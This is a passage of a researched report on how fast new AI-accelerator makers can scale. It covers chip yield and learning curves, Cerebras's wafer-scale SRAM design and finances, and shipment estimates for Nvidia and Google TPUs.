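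The 7% monthly gain is probably a percentage of the existing yield, not percentage points. Six months of 7% growth ending at 70% implies a yield of about 47% in May. Six months of seven-point gains would imply only 28%, which seems too low for a product already on sale. Growth of 7% a month can't last much longer, because it would take the yield past 100% within six months.

Intel's 70% also casts doubt on the analyst's estimate of 85% for the second quarter, though the two numbers may measure different things. Kuaikeji's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) points out that Tan didn't say whether 70% was the share of dies that function, the share that also meet their speed and power targets, or the share Intel can sell. If it is the functional yield of a one square centimetre die, the defect density is about 0.38 and an 8 square centimetre die with no spare cores would yield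 about 12%, not the 33% that follows from the analyst's estimate. Earlier in the year, the research firm BlueFin suggested that 18A had probably reached a density near 0.1, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*, but a process with that density should yield about 90% on a small die.

Intel has also cut the cost of 18A by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*) since the first quarter of 2026 (CFi.CN, 2026, *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹*). Two quarters of 7% monthly yield growth would cut the cost of a good die by a third, so yield probably explains most of the saving. Intel's foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, so the early part of a learning curve can be expensive even when yields and costs are improving.

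### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

Irwin and Klenow studied how fast chipmakers learned and how much they learned from one another. They used quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips.

They had prices but no cost data, and a falling price can mean stronger competition instead of falling costs. They therefore used a model in which each company chooses its output in light of its rivals' output, and a company with a larger market share charges a larger markup:

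marginal cost = price × (1 − s ÷ e)

Here s is market share, and e, set at 1.8, measures how strongly demand responds to price. A company that makes every chip on the market has s = 1, so at a price of $10 its marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip, is $4.40. If rivals enter and its share drops to 10%, the price falls to about $4.70 even without any learning. The model also allows for companies that sell at low prices at first to gain experience.

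Irwin and Klenow then defined a company's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's, and estimated that fraction from the data. The learning rate averaged 20%, somewhat below the 28% that industry reports often quoted. A chip made by another company added about a third as much to a company's experience as one of its own. Foreign rivals' output counted as much as domestic rivals', and Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

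A company learned less from each chip a rival made than from each of its own, but its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many, so most of its experience came from them. Suppose six companies have each made a million chips. Each has experience equivalent to its own million plus 30% of the other five million, or 2.5 million chips in total. A newcomer that has made none has experience equivalent to 30% of all six million, or 1.8 million. At a 20% learning rate, its costs would start only 11% above those of the established companies.

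Experience with one generation of DRAM chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to one-megabit. When makers moved to the 64-kilobit chip, seven companies without DRAM production experience entered the market and five left. This is encouraging for new entrants, since established makers lose part of their advantage with each new generation.

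*Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied EPROM, a kind of memory that keeps its contents without power. It also found that companies learned mainly from their own output and partly from rivals', but, unlike the earlier evidence, it found that learning passed widely from one generation of chips to the next.

Irwin and Klenow's estimates also have weaknesses. When they added a time trend, the average learning rate was still 18%, but the rate for one-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1% while the rate for four-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. They also had no data on research spending after production began, so some of the improvement they attributed to practice could have come from research.

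### Foundries, 2004 to 2019

Unlike accelerator entrants, memory makers both design and make their own chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries, using 17,089 survey responses from chip designers, who reported the price, quantity, specifications and country of manufacture of wafers they had bought. Their estimate of the learning rate depended heavily on what they counted as experience.

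| Output that counts as experience | Estimated learning rate |
|---|---|
| The same country's wafers on the same node | 4.5% |
| Plus that country's wafers on other nodes | 12.4% |
| Plus other countries' wafers on the same node | 22.3% |

The reason is how late entrants priced their wafers. When Chinese foundries began making 90nm wafers, they charged less than Taiwan and Japan had at the start, and their prices then fell slowly. That looks like very little learning if only China's own output counts, but if foreign output counts too, China began partway down the curve. Follower countries on other nodes showed the same pattern.

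A low starting price could also reflect a subsidy that a government gave only in the early years. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and steady subsidies, but they can't rule this out. They also know only the country of each foundry, so they treat each country as a single company. The 22.3% estimate is probably less certain than its agreement with older estimates suggests.

In their preferred version, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from a foreign wafer on the same node, and between five and six times as much as from one of its own wafers on another node. As in the memory industry, the rest of the world makes so many more wafers that the foundry probably learns more from them in total. The researchers suggest that customers and toolmakers carry much of this knowledge between foundries. If ASML and TSMC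 solve a problem together, ASML's engineers may take what they learned to the next foundry. But companies can stop sharing, or governments can stop them from sharing, and an entrant cut off from these relationships would learn much more slowly.

### Does more output cause lower costs?

All these estimates rely on costs falling while cumulative output rises. Suppose output doubles every year, and toolmakers supply better machines that cut costs by 20% a year, however many chips anyone makes. A graph of cost against cumulative output would show a 20% learning curve, even though output caused none of the saving. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that the data usually cannot separate the two effects and that the estimated learning rate will generally be too high.

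The effect of learning is also hard to separate from the effects of scale and investment. A company that makes more chips often does so in a larger fab with newer machines, and the larger fab spreads the cost of buildings and engineers over more wafers. Lower costs can also raise output. If a chip gets cheaper for a reason other than learning, customers buy more of it, and cumulative output rises.

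Wartime production avoids part of this problem, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons rather than because they had become cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American production in the Second World War, when output, cumulative output and time did not all move together. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued anyway.

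If that split held for chips, a measured learning rate of 20% would reflect a true learning rate of about 10%, and ten times the cumulative output would cut costs by 30%, not 52%. The split may be different for chips, since wartime factories made mostly aircraft, vehicles and ships. An entrant and its rivals all get the cost reductions that come with time by waiting, but the entrant has to produce to get the rest.

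### Whose learning is it?

An entrant that uses TSMC benefits from the work TSMC's engineers have already done to remove defects for other customers. It also benefits from TSMC's design rules, the limits on layout that every customer follows. If an arrangement of wires in one company's chip prints badly, TSMC can forbid it in later designs, so an entrant avoids mistakes that Nvidia or Apple made.

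The entrant's own growth adds almost nothing to this shared experience. Its 27,000 wafers a year are about 1.4% of TSMC's annual 3nm output. Even if TSMC had made only one year's worth of 3nm wafers so far, the entrant's wafers would cut the cost per wafer by less than half a percent at a 20% learning rate.

| What there is to learn | Who learns it | What an entrant starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Defects, machine settings and uptime on a node | The foundry | Almost all of it |
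| Stacking memory | The memory maker | All of it, inside the stacks it buys |
| Joining chips in a package | The packager, with each customer | The method, but not the behaviour of its own package |
| Faults in the circuit design | The designer | What its engineers learned elsewhere |
| Which tests catch weak chips | The designer and its testing company | Very little |
| Failures in servers and software | The designer and its customers | Nothing |

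The foundry also decides how much of the saving to pass on. An entrant that pays by the wafer benefits when yield improves, because it gets more good dies for the same money. If the wafer itself becomes cheaper to make, TSMC can keep the difference, and in 2026 customers expected the price of a 3nm wafer to rise by 15% while the process was still maturing. TSMC has been more generous in the past. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the typical wafer from Taiwan would have cost 9% more if its foundries had ignored the value of future learning when they set prices. Some contracts also protect the customer while yields are still low. The American chip company Integrated Device Technology had a contract with TSMC that required a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers.

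In the lower rows of the table, the entrant has to learn for itself, so its own volume matters. Suppose a fault in the power supply disables one accelerator in 10,000 each year. An entrant with 50,000 in use sees five failures a year and may attribute them to chance, while one with 500,000 sees about one a week. Its engineers can then find the cause, change the design and add a test that catches the fault in the factory. Nvidia has been collecting such evidence for many years, and its suppliers can't give it to a competitor.

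Memory limits how much learning can save. A package like the Blackwell B200 contains about $2,900 of HBM and $2,100 of dies and packaging work. If a tenfold increase in cumulative output cut the $2,100 to 48% of that amount and the price of memory stayed the same, the total would fall 22%, from $5,000 to about $3,900. The entrant would get all of that saving only if TSMC passed its savings on.

### Can AI speed up the learning?

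One engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States argues that even AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed would make little difference to chip production. The engineer estimates that such AI would raise annual growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 14 or 15 years instead of almost 18.

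The main reason is that engineers still have to run wafers. A chip goes through thousands of process steps that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only at high volume, and the fab's sensors may not record the signal that would explain them. The engineer adds that concrete takes weeks to harden, equipment needs long trials, and lead times for lithography machines would barely change. Humanoid robots wouldn't help much either, because automated systems already move the wafers in a modern fab.

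A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose one round of yield learning takes 14 weeks in the fab and four weeks of analysis. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, each round would still take 14 weeks, so the fab could fit in at most 29% more rounds a year.

But engineers might also need fewer rounds if AI helped them learn more from each wafer, by choosing better experiments or spotting faults from inspections halfway through the process. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes combining a simulated DRAM process with machine learning to find systematic failures using fewer test wafers. Lam sells chipmaking equipment and software, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the approach targets the weakest step in the engineer's argument.

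The estimate also covers wafer capacity, which is only part of what determines the number of accelerators. If AI helped cut the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 defects per square centimetre, each wafer would give 40% more good 8 square centimetre dies without any new machines. This one-off gain would be larger than the extra growth the engineer expects from several years of added capacity.

The 14% baseline already looks low for the newest processes. TSMC said in April that it was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity, with five 2nm fabs starting mass production in 2026 (TechNode). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* gives growth of 70% a year through 2028 for the 2nm family, which started from almost nothing. ASML planned to raise shipments of its standard EUV machines by about 30% a year. Customers' money is driving this expansion, and it has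 probably added more growth than the engineer expected from AI. The engineer said the argument would change if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, but ASML's plans in July reached only about 110 by 2028. The 20% to 30% uplift, which the engineer calls a guess, is best read as a judgement about which constraints will hold.

Results from fabs in 2026 are useful but modest. Intel used AI agents to monitor important equipment for eight months, and the agents found signs of trouble 30% faster. One case saved about $7.5 million a year (Lee, 2026, *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*). That saving is about 0.1% of what Intel's foundry business would lose in a year at its third-quarter rate. Intel hasn't said how much the agents added to yield, which would be the more important figure.

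Nvidia and Siemens reported a much larger gain in a narrower task, speeding up computational lithography by as much as 12 times (Lee (2026), in *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*). This calculation adjusts the patterns on a mask so that they print correctly despite the blurring of light. Speeding it up shortens the wait for new masks but not the time it takes to process wafers.

AI may help more with design, where the entrant does most of its own learning. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, said in October that its new Maestro models gave results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model (Downing 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). Synopsys, its main rival, has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times in one part of the work. Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against assuming that such gains shorten the time to deliver a chip by the same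 amount. An AI agent can write new circuit code in minutes, but engineers then have to verify that it still meets every requirement, and a small change may force them to repeat most of the checks.

*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Shibo Chen, 2026) takes the opposite view. Chen, an architect at the accelerator company Tenstorrent, says that design problems that used to take weeks now often take days, and expects many advanced chips to take six to nine months to develop. Chen adds that companies will then run into manufacturing limits sooner.

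Suppose an entrant's project takes 30 months, with 18 months of design and two six-month rounds of wafers and packaging. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the project would still take almost 14 months. It would fall within Chen's range only if the first chips also worked, which would cut the total to just under eight months. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, the first chips worked in only 14% of projects, and 75% of projects ran late. A vendor sponsored the survey, and companies reported their own results, but it suggests that AI could help an entrant most by catching serious faults before tape-out. Catching one would save six months, because the foundry would not have to make the chip twice.

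## Designing a chip that avoids the scarce parts

AI tools may help an entrant finish its design sooner, but the entrant still has to queue for 3nm wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM if the design needs them. Cerebras designed an accelerator, the WSE-3, that needs none of them. TSMC makes it on a 5nm process, and its memory is on the same piece of silicon as its cores.

### Fast memory, but only 44 gigabytes

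The WSE-3 covers most of a wafer and uses spare cores to replace defective ones. About half of its area is SRAM, a fast memory that other processors include in small amounts. SRAM typically needs six transistors to store one bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the WSE-3's memory speed at 21 petabytes a second, about 2,600 times that of the eight HBM stacks on a Blackwell B300.

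That speed matters most while a model is writing an answer, because the accelerator has to read most of the parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). A GPU serving one user spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its operator serves many users at once. Each pass through the parameters then gives every user a token, but each user gets tokens more slowly. The WSE-3 can keep its cores supplied with data even for one user.

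The drawback is memory capacity. The WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 for a B300. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least 12 wafers. Each conversation also needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

Cerebras splits a large model by layer. The first wafer computes the first few layers and sends the result to the next wafer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 runs on four wafers this way. This works because the intermediate results are much smaller than the parameters, but each handover adds a delay. A single request also keeps only one wafer busy at a time, so keeping 12 wafers busy takes at least 12 batches of requests in progress, all with KV caches competing for the same SRAM. A large model therefore pushes the operator back towards serving many users at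 once.

Cerebras can't easily fix this by connecting the wafers with faster links. A WSE-3 exchanges data with the outside at 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of the speed of the links on one Blackwell GPU. TSMC prints the wafer as 84 identical rectangles, so adding circuits for external links to one would add them to all 84. Most of those circuits would be in the middle of the wafer, where they would take up space and connect to nothing.

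A newer process wouldn't add much memory either. Cerebras' first chip had 18 gigabytes of SRAM on a 16nm process, its second had 40 on 7nm, and the WSE-3 has 44 on 5nm. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and on the most common 3nm process they are the same size as on 5nm. Cerebras therefore loses less than most designers by staying on 5nm, but it will need another way to add memory, such as bonding a second wafer on top.

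### A $20,000 wafer in a $450,000 system

The wafer is a small part of the cost of making a Cerebras system. Xie and colleagues estimate that the wafer costs about $20,000 and the parts for the whole system, including a separate memory server, cost about $450,000.

Much of the rest is spent on parts that Cerebras had to develop for a chip this size. The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, and custom modules from the American company Vicor convert the power to about one volt on the other side of the circuit board. Xie and colleagues think these modules cost almost as much as TSMC's work. Heating would crack an ordinary package of this width, so Cerebras designed its own connector, cooling plate and assembly tools. It also pays for a separate set of masks for each batch of wafers, so that the upper wiring layers route around that batch's defects.

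The memory server has six terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which stores KV caches that don't fit on the wafer. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate from $350,000 to $450,000 because memory prices rose. The $100,000 increase is about what the shortage would add, since six terabytes cost around $90,000 at the third-quarter average of $15 per gigabyte. Cerebras avoided HBM but still pays more for memory because HBM has made ordinary DRAM scarce.

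### Groq and ordinary memory

Groq, another American start-up, also kept its models in SRAM but used chips of ordinary size. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology and hired much of its staff, in a deal that Xie and colleagues value at about $20 billion. Nvidia plans to make a new Groq chip, the LP30, with about 500 megabytes of SRAM, so it would take 88 of them to match the memory of one WSE-3. LP30s are easier to join together than WSE-3s because each has much faster external links.

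The table compares three sets of hardware that Xie and colleagues treat as roughly equal in cost, at around $1 million.

| Hardware | Fast memory in total | Links from each chip to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Cerebras system | 44 gigabytes | 150 gigabytes a second |
| 50 Groq LP30s | 25 gigabytes | 1,200 gigabytes a second |
| 16 Blackwell B300s | 4,600 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes a second |

A designer can also use ordinary memory, which is slower than HBM but still allows a large capacity. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced such an accelerator, the AI200, with 768 gigabytes per card of the type of memory used in phones. At Micron's ratio, this memory takes a third as many DRAM wafers per gigabyte as HBM, and it needs no interposer. But the designer has to compete with phone makers for it in a tight market.

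Ordinary memory suits work in which nobody is waiting for each word. An accelerator with eight DDR5 modules running a 100-gigabyte model generates about four tokens a second for each user. If it handles 200 documents at once, it produces about 800 tokens a second in total, which is enough for summarising documents overnight. Ordinary memory also slows the accelerator less when the model reads a prompt, because the accelerator can process thousands of tokens in one pass through the parameters.

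SRAM is worth its cost when users will pay for speed, for example in live coding assistance or in software agents that must finish one step before starting the next. There is some evidence that they will. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Xie and colleagues' analysis, spent 80% of its AI budget on that version in April 2026.

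HBM is still better for long inputs and many users. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. Many were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras' public service then accepted. They estimate that running DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, could take 24 Cerebras systems with about one terabyte of SRAM in total. The same money would buy five Nvidia racks with 100 terabytes of HBM.

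Cerebras says its design is not limited to small models. In June it was running trials of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at nearly 1,000 tokens a second, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). By August Cerebras was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second. These results show that large models can run on the wafers, but not how much each token costs. The company's cloud business had a gross margin of about 42% in the second quarter, excluding some accounting items, so its customers were paying at least enough to cover the direct costs.

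Cerebras is also working with AMD and Amazon to split each request between two kinds of chip. An AMD GPU or an Amazon Trainium processes the prompt, and Cerebras's wafer generates the answer. Cerebras says the combination with AMD raises output up to fivefold at the same speed. Both pairings bring back the need for scarce parts, because AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium use HBM.

### Capacity, output and sales

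In August 2026, Cerebras announced a more than tenfold rise in assembly capacity. The increase depends on contract manufacturers, which already had factories and staff. As recently as May, Xie and colleagues reported that Cerebras did its own assembly. Cerebras said its wafer supply was secure, but described itself only as "well positioned" with suppliers of other components. A shortage of Vicor's modules or the custom cooling plates could still keep output below that capacity.

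Cerebras doesn't publish how many systems it builds. Xie and colleagues expected its wafer orders at TSMC to rise substantially each quarter through 2026.

Cerebras's sales have grown much more slowly than its manufacturing capacity, which rose tenfold in one year. Core revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). Core revenue leaves out data-centre costs that customers reimburse and adds back an accounting deduction for shares promised to customers. Cerebras now expects $940 million to $960 million for the whole year, and three times as much in 2027 (International Business Times, *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal*, 2026). If both forecasts prove right, revenue will have risen about 5.6-fold in two years.

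The difference arises partly because Cerebras increasingly rents out its computers instead of selling them. If a customer buys a system for $2 million, Cerebras records the whole amount that quarter, but if the customer pays the same amount to use it over four years, the company records $125,000 a quarter. In the third quarter, cloud revenue rose 265% to $141.9 million while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

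Cerebras's accounts suggest that it wasn't building up a stock of unsold systems. Its inventories fell from $64 million to $33 million in the first half of 2026, while the value of its property and equipment rose from $437 million to $987 million. The property and equipment figure includes data-centre fittings as well as computers, so it doesn't show how many systems Cerebras built.

### Buildings and power

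Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in June that a lack of data-centre space was the limiting factor on the company's growth, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras doubled its revenue. The stock fell anyway*. The company was renting back some of its own systems from a customer because it could not install new ones fast enough. Its finance chief expected the rentals and the cost of building out its own capacity to take 10 to 15 percentage points off its margins in 2026.

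A company with slow sales has an obvious reason to blame buildings instead of weak demand. But it would have little reason to rent back machines it had already sold unless other customers were waiting.

Cerebras' design makes suitable buildings harder to find. Each system needs about 100 litres of coolant a minute, or four litres a minute per kilowatt, while most cooling equipment follows an Nvidia standard of 1.5. The coolant also has to be colder, about 21 degrees Celsius, while Nvidia's racks accept up to 45. An Nvidia data centre can often cool its water with outside air, but the Cerebras site in Oklahoma has a large chiller plant. The next system, the CS-4, uses the same processor at higher power and was close to full production in November. Xie and colleagues expect it to need about the same flow per kilowatt as Nvidia's systems.

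The smallest-input rule applies to deployment too, because a company can switch on only as many systems as it has powered space for. If each system needs 35 kilowatts, including its memory server and cooling, a factory that builds 1,000 a month produces enough systems to use another 420 megawatts every year. In August, Cerebras had about 600 megawatts in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. In November it had about 700, enough for about 20,000 systems at 35 kilowatts each.

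A data centre takes one to two years to build, Epoch AI estimates, and may then have to wait for a grid connection. An assembly line is usually much quicker to add. American utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion by 2030 to meet the demand. An entrant that doubles its assembly capacity without having signed for power could end up storing finished computers that it has no power to run.

An entrant that sells its chips doesn't have to build data centres, but a shortage of them can still delay its orders. Morgan Stanley cited data-centre infrastructure when it cut its forecast for Amazon's Trainium. Customers with limited power will also compare how much revenue each chip design can earn per megawatt. Chips that rely on SRAM generally produce fewer tokens per watt than GPUs serving many users at once, so the operator has to charge more per token to earn the same revenue.

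### One foundry and a few customers

Cerebras depends on TSMC for every wafer. Another foundry would have to learn how to print wiring across the gaps between dies, which took TSMC and Cerebras more than two years. TSMC is also converting some 5nm machines to 3nm work, but Cerebras needs few wafers. Reaching 750 megawatts with 35-kilowatt systems would take about 21,000 systems, or roughly 600 wafers a month over three years.

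OpenAI agreed to buy that amount of computing in December 2025, for delivery in stages between 2026 and 2028. It will use each stage for three or four years, with a possible extension to five, and can buy another 1,250 megawatts. The contract is worth more than $20 billion, and OpenAI also reimburses costs such as data-centre rent and power.

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion to help it start. At $450,000 in parts per system, this would cover about 2,200 systems, a tenth of what the contract requires. The loan carries 6% interest, but OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing or hardware. Repayment takes three years and starts once Cerebras has delivered the first 250 megawatts. If the contract ends for any reason except a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once. Cerebras had enough to do so at the end of June, with $8.6 billion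 in cash and short-term investments, but it would also lose most of its future revenue.

Cerebras also gave OpenAI the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. The shares were worth about $3.3 billion just before the third-quarter results. OpenAI earns most of them as Cerebras delivers capacity, and some only if OpenAI buys the additional 1,250 megawatts. Xie and colleagues calculate that the shares amount to a discount of up to 10% on what OpenAI pays. Few entrants could get a contract this large without a similar concession.

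Late buildings would therefore delay the revenue from OpenAI and the repayment of its loan. Cerebras's other large customers include Amazon, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and an Abu Dhabi university. At the end of September, Cerebras had $26.1 billion in contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. That total probably understates how far the customer base is widening. In August it included nothing from Amazon or other large cloud companies, according to Yang in *Cerebras电话会*, and Cerebras did not sign its agreement with Microsoft until October. Feldman expects revenue from Microsoft to start in the first quarter of 2027, but the companies have not disclosed how much computing the agreement covers.

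## How fast recent accelerator makers have grown

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have shipped accelerators on a much larger scale than Cerebras. Their records show how long a design takes to reach volume production and how fast output can rise afterwards.

### From first code to volume production

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding what kinds of arithmetic the chip will do, how much memory it needs and which manufacturing process it will use. They then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the chip in each clock cycle. Other engineers simulate the code to find mistakes and turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. The company then tapes out, sending the finished design to be manufactured.

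*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, puts the typical time from RTL to bring-up, when engineers power up and test the first chips, at about 18 months on advanced nodes. Making and packaging the wafers takes five to seven of those months, which leaves about a year for design. The article concludes that many kinds of organisation could develop a new chip, but the 18 months exclude the architecture work and everything after the first chips arrive.

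During bring-up, engineers run small test programs and then whole AI models, and compare the results with their simulations. They can work around some faults in software or by running the chip more slowly, but others need a new version of the silicon. The first version is conventionally called A0. A version that changes only the wiring is called A1 and adds perhaps three and a half to five months, while one that changes the transistors is called B0 and adds five to seven. In a 2024 industry survey, 86% of projects needed at least one new version, so the average project should expect to lose at least three to six months this way.

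| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Often six months or more |
| RTL to tape-out | About 12 months |
| First wafers, packaging and bring-up | About 6 months |
| Each redesign | 3.5–7 months |
| Qualification, racks and first deliveries | 2–6 months |
| Rise to full volume | 6–12 months |

The last two rows are rough estimates based on recent launches. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, first shipped in late 2024 and made up nearly 70% of the company's computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The rows add up to 32 to 42 months without a redesign, and about three to four years with one.

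Redesigns delay even the largest companies. Google is developing a TPU with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, and a failed tape-out in the second half of 2025 delayed it by several months, according to the investor newsletter FundaAI. Production is now due to ramp up in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Google has also gone from releasing a TPU every two years to releasing two in a single year (Peddie, in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*). A company can launch chips more often without shortening its projects. If each project takes 36 months, six teams starting six months apart can launch a chip every six months. A start-up with one team has to wait three years for its second chip, unless it starts that chip before it knows whether the first one sells.

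### Estimating how many have shipped

Accelerator makers rarely publish unit numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them, using a different method for each company.

Epoch AI's model estimates Nvidia's shipments by splitting the company's revenue from computing products among its chips, based on its comments to investors, and dividing by estimated prices. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, compared with the model's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

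The estimate for Google starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the TPU. Subtracting networking products and the chips Broadcom sells to Meta leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion of TPU sales in 2024. The estimated price of each TPU is its estimated manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. The resulting median prices include about $2,700 for the small TPU v5e and $12,000 for the TPUv7.

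AMD doesn't report revenue from its Instinct accelerators separately from that of its server processors, but it has said that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's earlier central estimate, based on satellite images of data centres and Amazon's statements, was 2.5 million, which shows how wrong such estimates can be when a company reveals little. Epoch AI cut the figure in March, according to its *Changelog*.

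Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Growth rates are less certain because the errors in two estimates can compound. If one year's estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5 and a later year's is too high by the same factor, a real fourfold increase looks like a ninefold one. Errors that affect both years in the same way, such as a consistently wrong profit margin, cancel out.

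### Nvidia since 2022

Nvidia started selling GPUs for general computing in 2007, so it had 15 years of experience before the AI boom. Its revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Dividing those figures by Epoch AI's prices gives about 0.8 million accelerators in fiscal 2023 and about 4 million in fiscal 2025, a fivefold rise.

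Computing power rose about twelvefold over the same two years. In 2022 Nvidia mostly sold the A100, which does about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. By 2024 it was mostly selling Hopper chips such as the H100 and had begun shipping Blackwell.

The difference widened in 2025. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, Nvidia shipped units at a rate of a little over 4 million a year, hardly more than the year before, while the total computing power of those units more than doubled. Nvidia still had to buy far more from its suppliers, because each Blackwell needs more silicon and memory than a Hopper.

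The Taiwanese firm Fubon Research estimates that Nvidia will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. If the estimate is right, Nvidia took about four years to increase units tenfold and less than two years to increase computing power tenfold.

### Google's TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015 to run its services in its own data centres. The company did not need to find outside buyers, and it could improve the design for years before volumes became large.

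In 2024 Google probably bought between 1.2 million and 2.7 million TPUs, depending on the mix of the cheap v5e and the larger v5p. The mix makes almost no difference to the total computing power, because both chips gave about the same performance per dollar. The year's purchases come to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 140,000 a quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs. If the average chip was only as powerful as a TPUv7, that is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 13 times the quarterly average for 2024. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7, so Google achieved its tenfold increase in computing power in about two years mostly by switching to better chips.

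Epoch AI understands that TPU production moves from one model to the next with little overlap, while Nvidia and AMD sell two generations side by side for several quarters. Google can do this because it decides when to stop using an old model, whereas Nvidia has to wait for its customers. These quick switches make estimates of total TPU computing power sensitive to the assumed timing of each switch. When Epoch AI revised its estimate of the production schedule in January 2026, its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

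Since the second quarter of 2026, Google has also delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres (Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*). It expects most of the revenue from existing agreements to come in 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that these sales will rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

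### Did Google cut its 2026 target?

Early in the TPU boom, press reports claimed that Google had cut its 2026 TPU production target from around 4 million to 3 million because Nvidia had reserved much of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The evidence is weak. Briefly's *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* repeats a 24/7 Wall St. article, which credits the Korea Economic Daily. Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes, so outsiders can't check whether it ever had such a target.

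The 4 million figure may have been an outside forecast. A post by Dan Nystedt, carried by Longport in December 2025, described it as one and said CoWoS shortages had made it wrong. A month later, JPMorgan raised its own 2026 TPU forecast to 3.7 million because TSMC was adding packaging capacity faster than the bank had expected (Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026)).

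The supposed cause, a shortage of components, is better supported. Fubon Research expected TPU shipments in 2026 to fall short of most forecasts because of CoWoS (Zuhair, in *Google’s TPUs May Deliver ‘Impressive’ Performance*). Liu and Chen, in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*, named memory as a second limit, and TrendForce later reported that Google had secured key components late. Shipments seem to have been closer to 3 million than 4 million. Broadcom shipped 800,000 in the third quarter, a rate of 3.2 million a year, and its shipments were lower earlier in 2026. Google probably got fewer TPUs than it wanted, whether or not it formally lowered a target.

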